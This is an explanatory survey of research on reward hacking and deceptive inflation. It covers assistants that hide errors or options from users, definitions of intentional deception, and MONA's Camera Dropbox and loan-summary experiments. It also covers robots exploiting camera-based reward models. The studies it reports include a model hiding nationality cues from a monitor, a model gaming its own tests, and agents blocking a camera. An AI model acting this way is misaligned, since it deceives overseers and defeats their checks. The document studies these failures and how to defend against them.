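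Often the best assistant reveals its own errors. In one example, an assistant's attempt to install software works half the time, and logging is off by default. The human can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

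This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA and will install one of them, but only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. It wouldn't need to do this if it could tell the human which ones work, but Emmons and colleagues point out that reading messages takes time and that people may misunderstand them.

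Interference can also help an assistant learn what the human wants. In another example, the human must choose between two computers that both run on ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look as if it runs on graphics chips. The choice reveals which type the human prefers, and the assistant later uses this to schedule a job. This is closer to feigning than to filtering, since the human chooses based on false information. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the human can tell it the preference.

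The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. The human must choose between two command options. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference in value looks larger. With the manual, the human often errs when the better option is worth only 1, and averages 3.86. With the summary, the better option always appears to be worth 4, and the human averages 3.93. This small gain comes entirely from withholding true information.

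They also simulated a human choosing among five products, where the human and the assistant each knew something different about the products' quality. An assistant with no private information only did harm by hiding products. The more the assistant knew, the more products it could usefully hide, up to the point where it was hiding too much of what the human knew. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for the human.

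Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, while a user who doesn't know this may conclude that the missing versions don't exist. An evaluator therefore can't treat every gap in a log as misconduct, and whether a gap misleads depends partly on what the evaluator knows about the agent. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they have hidden something and let users restore it.

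### Does deception require intention?

The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to what the agent was trying to do. Lang and colleagues base it on Park and colleagues' definition of deception as the systematic production of false beliefs. Other researchers think intention is essential to deception. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

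The paper's example is a game in which a defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender but can't see which kind it faces. The defender can retreat or stand firm. It gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for standing firm when strong or retreating when weak. Since most defenders are strong, the attacker doesn't attack a defender that stands firm. A weak defender therefore gets 2 points if it bluffs by standing firm, but only 1 if it retreats, because it is then attacked.

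Sahbane and colleagues decide whether the bluff is intentional by asking what the defender would do if the attacker were certain to hold back anyway. A weak defender would then retreat and get 3 points. The bluff's only purpose is therefore to prevent the attack, so the bluff is intentional.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a general definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The definition separates aims from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were guaranteed, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire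 even if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

One reason to include intention is that related ideas, such as manipulation, responsibility and blame, depend on it. Ward and colleagues also object to the cautious wording researchers often prefer, such as saying that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, because the meaning is unclear. Their definition can be tested on a system's behaviour, without any claim about what the system experiences.

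Definitions based only on effects can also include too much. Suppose a forward learns to dribble better, which raises J from 0.3 to 0.6, but also stumbles more often at high speed. The referee mistakes some of the stumbles for fouls, which brings J_obs to 0.7. Overestimation and observed return have both risen, so this counts as deceptive inflation compared with the old policy, although the player has improved and isn't trying to fool anybody. The theorem avoids such cases by using the best policy as the reference, but the definition alone doesn't.

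The first objection is that there is no agreed account of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the concept as contested and quotes a standard textbook on multi-agent systems, in which Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues themselves report that Pacchiardi and colleagues left intention out of a definition of lying because it isn't clearly defined for language models. They also cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes" and "intends" to describe AI systems.

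The test for intention also has a practical problem. It depends on how an agent would respond to a changed situation, so it is reliable only if the agent adapts whenever it would gain by doing so. The policy that controlled the robot hand would probably have kept making the same movement even if the evaluators had started to approve of everything, because such a policy changes only with more training. It might fail the test for intention while misleading the evaluators just as thoroughly. If the label "deceptive" depended on intention, engineers could excuse the behaviour that training on partial observations is most likely to produce.

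The effects are therefore enough to decide whether training has gone wrong, and J and J_obs measure them. The intention test is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the referee changes. If engineers give the evaluator a complete record, an agent that suppresses errors to keep the log tidy will continue, while one that does so to gain credit should stop or look for another way to hide its failures.

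Sahbane and colleagues also used their definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method removes the signaller's influence on the other player during training. In the game with the attacker, this produced an honest defender. In another game, the signaller could earn points only by giving the other player information, so it learned nothing when its influence was removed. Similarly, a footballer who couldn't affect the referee's decisions would have no reason to dive, but also couldn't win a free kick for a real foul.

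Their other method checks each new policy for intentional deception during training and rejects any that fails. It produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every situation that could arise, which is feasible only in games as small as these.

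## Blocking the camera: short planning horizons as a remedy, 2025 to 2026

A learner that knows what the evaluator noticed can correct some of the evaluator's mistakes, but engineers often lack this information. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried leaving the mistakes in place and limiting how far ahead training looks. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. If an agent must block a camera several moves before it gains anything, training that ignores later gains gives it no reason to block the camera. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in a small grid called Camera Dropbox and in two tasks for language models.

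### A camera, two boxes and a hole

Camera Dropbox is a smaller version of a puzzle that Armstrong described in *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). An agent pushes boxes around a four-by-four board with a hole in the bottom left corner. Two boxes start somewhere on the four central squares. A camera beyond the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so the episode ends as soon as the camera detects one there.

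The observed reward gives the agent 1 for every box it pushes into the hole and subtracts 0.01 per move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box, with the same penalty per move. The observed reward wrongly gives 1 for a second box, but this does no harm while the camera has a clear view, because the episode ends after the first.

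An agent can block the camera's view of the hole by pushing one box down into the bottom row. The agent then pushes the other box down the left-hand column into the hole. The episode continues, so the agent can walk round behind the first box and push that in as well.

| What the agent does | Observed return | Ideal return |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box with the camera clear | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
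| Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 1.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Pushes in no box for 50 moves | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Even if the agent uses all 50 moves to get both boxes in, it earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, more than the fastest honest finish earns. Under the ideal reward, the two boxes cancel out and only the penalty for moves remains. Blocking the camera raises the evaluation error from 0 to 2, a clear case of deceptive inflation.

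A reader of Armstrong's post suggested ending the episode whenever anything blocks the camera. Football's red card for players who cover their mouths works the same way. But somebody has to anticipate the obstruction to write such a rule, and Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if nobody did.

### Crediting one move at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a move with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

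r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the move itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. A move that earns no immediate reward can therefore be worth learning if it leads to later rewards.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits the move with

r₀ + A,

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the move helps with the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because training ignores later rewards. The approval is not, because the overseer looks ahead. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA asks the overseer about the action the agent takes.

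With a neural network, the method works as follows:

1. The agent plays an episode in the usual way.
2. The overseer scores each move without using what happened later.
3. The training program splits the episode into episodes of one move each, and adds the overseer's score to the reward for that move.
4. A standard algorithm trains the agent on these short episodes.

In Camera Dropbox, a program stood in for the overseer. It computed the best policy under the ideal reward and set the approval for reaching each position to the amount that policy would earn from there.

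Suppose an agent could finish honestly in 6 moves, or take 20 moves to block the camera and push in both boxes. (These numbers are invented, and γ is 1.) Ordinary training credits the first move of the honest plan with 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the blocking move with 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so the agent learns to block the camera.

Under MONA, the first honest move carries a penalty of 0.01 and leaves a position from which the overseer expects an honest finish in five moves, worth 0.95. The total is again 0.94. The blocking move also carries a penalty of 0.01. If it leaves a box in an awkward place, so that an honest finish would take eight more moves, the approval is 0.92 and the total is 0.91. The agent therefore learns to make the honest move. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that the box is blocking a camera, because the blocking move isn't very useful for the job the overseer has in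 mind and the gain from the second box comes too late to count.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if it could score higher by doing so. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval.

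### How far ahead the agent can safely plan

Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, running ten trials with ordinary rewards and ten with MONA. They published the results as curves. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and used both boxes | Pushed in one box as intended | Failed |
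|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These rates come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had succeeded only because its agents never happened to try blocking the camera. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked it. The agent stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch, so training had removed the incentive to block the camera.

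The approval came from a program that knew a second box was bad, but another set of tests makes it unlikely that this knowledge explains the result. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the neural network with value iteration, which calculates the best moves for a chosen planning horizon (the number of moves ahead that count), and added the same approval at every horizon. Agents with a horizon of one move behaved as intended, but longer horizons made blocking the camera more common, even though the overseer knew just as much.

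Armstrong had seen a similar pattern in an animated version of the original puzzle, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem*. With a planning depth of 6, the robot pushed one box into the hole and the camera stopped it. At a depth of 17, it started blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes.

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9 in the tests they describe. That is large compared with the differences between moves, since the honest move in the invented example beats the blocking move by only 0.03. With large errors, agents that planned only one move ahead often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon so that the real reward could guide them. Even then, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

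Removing the approval had a similar effect. An agent with a very short horizon learned almost nothing, since it could only learn from the final push into the hole. An agent with a longer horizon learned the task and avoided blocking the camera more reliably than agents with a very noisy overseer. Giving no approval can therefore be safer than giving very noisy approval, probably because random errors sometimes favour the moves that set up the trick.

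A safe planning horizon is long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn the exploit. In another version of the grid, with four partly transparent boxes, an agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setup. The more boxes it needed, the farther ahead it could plan without learning to block the camera. But engineers who don't know what the exploit is can't calculate how many moves it takes. If it takes no more moves than doing the task honestly, no horizon will allow the task and rule out the exploit, and only the overseer's approval can favour the honest method.

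### When the overseer checks the result

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that approval should depend on how good an action seems for the future, not on what actually happened. They warn against waiting to see how the action turns out, although this could help overseers avoid many mistakes. In the comments, one of them makes an exception for the action's immediate result, which the overseer can see without much danger.

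An experiment with simulated loan applications shows why later results differ. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using that summary. The designers wanted the model to ignore nationality, so a monitor took off points if the summary mentioned it. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers made up the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

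Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than this while almost never triggering the monitor. Its summaries described English applicants in more doubtful terms, and it then used that tone to make the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference. MONA gave the summary no credit for the later decision, so training did not reward the model for putting a hint in the summary.

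The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the research team, reports that in one run the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. A model may therefore learn to conceal something even if the evaluator would have rewarded openness.

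Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had that copy make the decision, and used the reward for the decision as the summary's approval. The model was still trained only one step ahead, but the hidden signals came back. It learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy.

The same thing could happen in Camera Dropbox. Suppose the overseer scores each move by letting a simple program finish the episode and adding up the observed reward. The program pushes boxes towards the hole until the episode ends, which happens after one box if the camera is clear. If the agent has blocked the camera, the program goes on to push in the second box, so the blocking move gets a higher score. No one designed the program to cheat, and the agent never plans beyond one move, but the overseer's approval still brings the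 later gain from blocking the camera into training.

Better predictions by the overseer can also lead the agent to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds a best policy if the approval equals what the best possible policy would go on to earn. Under the observed reward, the best policy is to block the camera, so an overseer who predicts that reward perfectly would approve of blocking it. For MONA to be safe, the overseer has to predict how well an action serves the designers' purpose, not how high the score will be.

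Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank overseers by how much their approval depends on outcomes. The safest overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better to estimate how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on results. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the hints about nationality and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer waits for the real result and credits every action that led to it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

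### A learned overseer

The overseer in Camera Dropbox was a program with an exact solution to the task. Heath replaced it with one that had to learn from examples. One simple statistical model estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to blocking the camera and using both boxes. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

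In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It seems to have run out of time in most of the others. Heath reports an average true return of −0.363, which is consistent with this explanation, since an agent that succeeded 11.9% of the time and otherwise wandered around for 50 moves would average between −0.38 and −0.32.

The result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe. This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to carry out a plan that needs two. Heath acknowledges this, and suggests that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or lead it to block the camera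 again. An ordinary agent with equally little training would be a useful comparison. If it didn't block the camera either, the result would not be evidence about the overseer.

Heath's design also loses part of MONA's appeal. MONA was meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise hacking, but Heath's second model needs examples that somebody has already identified as hacking to learn what leads to a blocked camera.

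### Exploits that need only one step

Like the approval-trained agents in the block-moving experiments of 2020, a MONA agent has no incentive to prepare an exploit but can still gain from one within reach. If a Camera Dropbox agent had one box already in the hole, the camera blocked, and the other box one push away, that push would immediately earn 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 under the scoring described above. Any other move would earn a negative reward, because the overseer can see no way to improve the position. A MONA agent would therefore push the second box in.

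Farquhar and colleagues used a programming task that has exploits of both kinds. A language model wrote ten tests for a problem, and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness, not their coverage. When asked for a program to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the task, MONA models scored lower on the observed reward but higher on separate tests that they had not written.

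Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model also sometimes cheated in the second step alone, by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A short horizon doesn't discourage this kind of cheating. In this task a penalty for long programs did, because listing every answer takes a lot of code.

Diving would be a one-step exploit if the referee awarded the free kick straight after the fall, because the reward would arrive within the agent's horizon. An overseer with the same view as the referee might also approve of the fall. MONA is therefore better suited to sensor blocking, which usually takes some preparation, than to feigning. Engineers can choose shorter steps so that each one does less harm and is easier to judge, but the overseer still has to judge each step correctly.

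As with decoupled approval, the agent will learn anything the overseer mistakenly approves of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that each action in a series could look best to the overseer and the series could still add up to an exploit. They argue that this is much less likely to happen by accident than through training that searches for it, but they offer no guarantee.

Short-sighted training also doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. To predict which action an overseer will approve of, a capable agent may have to think about the same long-term consequences as the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah take seriously the objection, associated with the researcher Richard Ngo, that such an agent might use this ability for its own goals. MONA training wouldn't reward the agent for doing so, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

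MONA can also make agents less capable, because they don't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. This would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the score can be wrong, a surprising plan with a high score may be a discovery or an exploit, and MONA gives up some discoveries to avoid exploits. Farquhar and colleagues did not think this tradeoff worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, for which they recommended closer monitoring. They intended MONA for later systems whose exploits people might be unable to detect.

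## Robots trained on camera-based reward models, 2026

MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes, but it does not make the evaluator more accurate. The evaluator for robots is increasingly a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Such a visual reward model needs only a camera and a sentence describing the task, whereas a reward formula often depends on measurements that are hard to get outside a simulator.

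### Eight frames and an instruction

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million recordings of robots and people doing manual tasks. Given eight frames of video and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", Robometer estimates for each frame how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is finished. It learned to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, in which a frame a quarter of the way through is labelled 0.25. Failed attempts have no simple labels like these, so the researchers included them in pairs of videos and trained the model to predict which video in each pair fits the instruction better. They also ran parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model that a robot can undo its progress. Finally, they paired videos with instructions for different tasks,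 for which the correct progress is 0.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that grade only the end of an attempt, from 1 for no success to 5 for a perfect result. Most of the available recordings showed successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting videos short and by having language models write new instructions that the robot in the video had carried out only partly or not at all. Under their rubric, a robot that handles the wrong object should get a 1.

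Real robots can learn from these models' scores. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a robot arm at first put a toy monkey on a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Training on a person's verdicts raised these rates to 75% and 90%. Training on RoboReward's scores instead raised them to 50% and 80%, while training on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, raised them only to 10% and 45%. Each rate comes from just 20 trials.

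The Gemini model scored one attempt 5 out of 5 even though the drawer stayed closed. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video, its output stated that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. They suggest that the model fills gaps in the visual evidence with what usually happens in such an action. A football referee can make the same kind of mistake when inferring a trip from a fall.

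When Liang and colleagues trained a robot on RoboReward's scores, RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the error. The robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when it was trained on Robometer's scores. But in later experiments, Robometer also rewarded robots for acting on the wrong object.

### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tasked a simulated robot arm with opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measured both drawers, but Robometer received only the camera frames.

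The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, without any reward model. The researchers trained it five times with Robometer's success probability for the last frame as the reward, and five times with the true completion of the task, meaning how far the middle drawer had opened. Every run used the same algorithm and 5,040 attempts. The researchers tested all the policies on the same 512 starting conditions. They then ran the initial policy and three policies trained with each reward on a real robot, with no further training and 120 trials per row of the table.

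| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points, and its small effect on wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. The runs differed only in the reward, so it must have caused the difference. On the real robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on true completion. The 95% interval for that difference is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

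Luo and colleagues later added three simulated runs for each reward. Across all eight, policies trained on Robometer scored 0.056 higher on Robometer than policies trained on true completion, but succeeded 4.5 points less often. They had a higher observed return and a lower true return, and they produced more of the failures that Robometer overrates, so they show deceptive inflation relative to the other policies.

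The problem occurred with more than one model. Three runs trained on RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Three more runs used the training procedure that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress throughout the attempt. They raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1.

### How a failure can spread when success scores higher

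On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Despite the higher average for successes, training doesn't discourage wrong-drawer failures, because it compares them mostly with attempts that achieve nothing.

Many training methods seek high scores while limiting how far the policy moves from where it started. In mathematical form, they maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old. A small β allows large changes. The policy that does best under this rule changes the share of each outcome as follows:

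new share ∝ old share × exp(score/β).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose every success scores 0.7, every wrong-drawer failure 0.6 and every other failure 0.2, and β is 0.5. These scores and β are illustrative, but the old shares are those of the initial policy.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
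| Success | 17.2% | 0.7 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 32% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 46.8 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 102.5 | 47% |

Training raises the share of successes most, but it also raises the share of attempts that open the wrong drawer, while other failures become rarer. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average of all attempts, which is 0.34 here. The break-even rule led to a similar conclusion, that cheating is most tempting when honest play is least likely to succeed. If the same robot already succeeded in 80% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14% and otherwise failed in 6%, the average would be 0.66, and mild training would make opening the wrong drawer rarer.

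Stronger training seems to solve the problem in this example only because every success gets the same score. With β at 0.05, about 90% of attempts succeed and 10% open the wrong drawer. Real scores vary, and under strong training the highest ones matter most. In a second drawer study, which began from a different policy, 13 of the 16 executions that Robometer scored highest opened the wrong drawer. One run used a simpler kind of training, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that shape its movements. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

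To find out how much of the main result the rule explains, Luo and colleagues applied it to the initial policy's own attempts. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Most of the change can therefore be explained by the robot doing more often what it already sometimes did. The rule predicted the size of the changes less well under some other rewards, because training also produces behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

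Selection alone can therefore favour behaviour that misleads the evaluator. The policy doesn't need a model of Robometer or of what the camera shows, and neither did the robot hand of 2017. The rule applies whether or not the policy intends to mislead.

A second task tested the rule with predictions made before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common if the decoy was in the favoured position but not if the target was. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts with the decoy there and fell from 18% to zero with the target there. As predicted, they also fell to zero in a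 third arrangement, where the decoy was sometimes blue. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

A flawed reward model doesn't always make wrong-object failures more common. Luo and colleagues ran the simpler kind of training 20 times, covering both tasks, two reward models and two algorithms, and these failures increased significantly in 11 of the runs.

### In view but misread

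A reward model can favor the wrong drawer even when the camera can see it clearly. Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again after changing the instruction to "open the top drawer". Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than those that opened the top one, with averages of 0.75 and 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average fell below 0.02 for every outcome. Robometer evidently distinguishes between kinds of task, but not between the drawers named in the instruction. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one, by 4.91 to 4.83 out of 5, although its rubric calls for a 1 when the robot handles the wrong object.

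The failure therefore comes partly from misinterpreting the evidence, not only from a limited view. Lang and Forré distinguish an evaluator who lacks information from one who lacks expertise, and a second camera would supply only information. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

The wording of an instruction can change the score a reward model gives the same video. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 sets of rephrased instructions. In one example, a model scored a robot's performance 1 when the instruction began "Pick radish, then place", and 5 when it began "After picking radish". When the researchers rewrote actions as goals or goals as actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same video both a failing and a passing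 score in 61% of cases. The larger of the two RoboReward models did so in 11%. Newer general-purpose models may be more consistent than those tested.

A robot can't choose the wording of its instruction, so it can't exploit this weakness directly. But engineers might train a robot on one phrasing without noticing that the model scores another quite differently.

### Why the usual checks missed it

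Before trusting a reward model, engineers commonly check that it scores successes above failures, and then that the robot succeeds more often as it trains. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

If one success and one failure are picked at random from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and successes outscored these 91.4% of the time. They outscored the other 72, the wrong-drawer failures, only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

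(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539)/424 = 0.85.

Good results on easy cases therefore hid near-chance performance on the cases that training would make more common. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models generally produce more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. That can be true even if an accurate model also teaches robots to fail in a particular way.

In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had previously achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The success rate did rise, but an engineer who counted only successes would have seen steady improvement and missed the new wrong-drawer failures.

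Luo and colleagues propose a more specific check. Engineers run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training should make wrong-object failures more common. The check takes a few hundred attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, and in seven they made the prediction before training.

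The check only catches failures that somebody has thought of and can recognise when they happen, either from the simulator's measurements or by watching the videos. It won't help if the people labelling the attempts make the same mistakes as the model.

### Putting the other objects back

Gentler training slowed the spread of wrong-drawer failures but didn't stop it. Changing the pictures given to Robometer, while leaving Robometer itself unchanged, worked better. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the scene for each frame, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and redraws the frame. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving but the drawer staying in place.

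On these frames, Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. The drop confirms that the upper drawer's movement was visible and that Robometer had been scoring it as progress.

Training on the redrawn frames raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. These effects were almost the same as those of training on true completion. On the real robot, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. On the stacking task, wrong stacks fell to zero in the arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

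Luo and colleagues also tried redrawing the frames without moving anything back, but wrong-object failures still became more common on both tasks. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, was much too strict for the drawers, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training under this rule cut the success rate from 17% to 5%.

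The remedy requires training in a simulator that can restore and edit past scenes. For these two tasks, the same simulator could measure success directly, so redrawing is more useful where success is hard to define but the relevant objects are easy to list. Redrawing also can't correct mistakes about the objects the instruction names. The robot hand of 2017 moved nothing it shouldn't have, so even with redrawing it would still have appeared to hold the ball.

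### Hidden evidence

Visual reward models also make mistakes because of what they can't see. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how firm a grip is, and that it may miss an important event in a long task because it uses so few frames.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained models to generate videos of robots carrying out instructions, using scores from existing video evaluators as the reward. Some videos scored well because blur, shadows or objects in the foreground hid physical errors. One of these received 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. These cases show that the evaluators can give flawed videos high scores, but they don't show that the models learned to hide errors, because the scores hardly rose during training.

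Their own evaluator first describes what it sees without knowing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what it expects. It then lists what the instruction requires, re-examines doubtful moments, and gives no credit if the video doesn't show enough to confirm an essential step. Under this rule, a robot earns no more by hiding a failure than by showing it. But a robot that did the job properly also gets no credit if its arm blocked the view, though another camera could make this less likely. As in the examples of overjustification, an agent trained this way might put effort into displaying its work.

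### More cameras

A camera's position can matter as much as the number of cameras. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted Robometer to several simulated tasks and measured the error in its progress estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. With two cameras, they either scored each view separately and averaged the scores, or had the model process both views together.

| Task and angle of the first camera | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, processed together |
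|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube, familiar angles | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Pushing a cube, far from the familiar angles | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking a cube, familiar angles | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

Moving the single camera more than doubled the error on the pushing task. Averaging in a second view helped with pushing but not with stacking. Processing both views together reduced the error in every case, by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. On real robots with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, the reduction was about 21%.

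Suppose the robot's arm hides the stack from one camera, and the model estimates 0.9 from that view, while the other camera clearly shows that the true value is 0.1. Averaging the two values gives 0.5, but a model that processes both views together can learn to rely on the camera with the better evidence. Tu and colleagues' joint version also received the camera positions, so combining the views may not explain the whole improvement.

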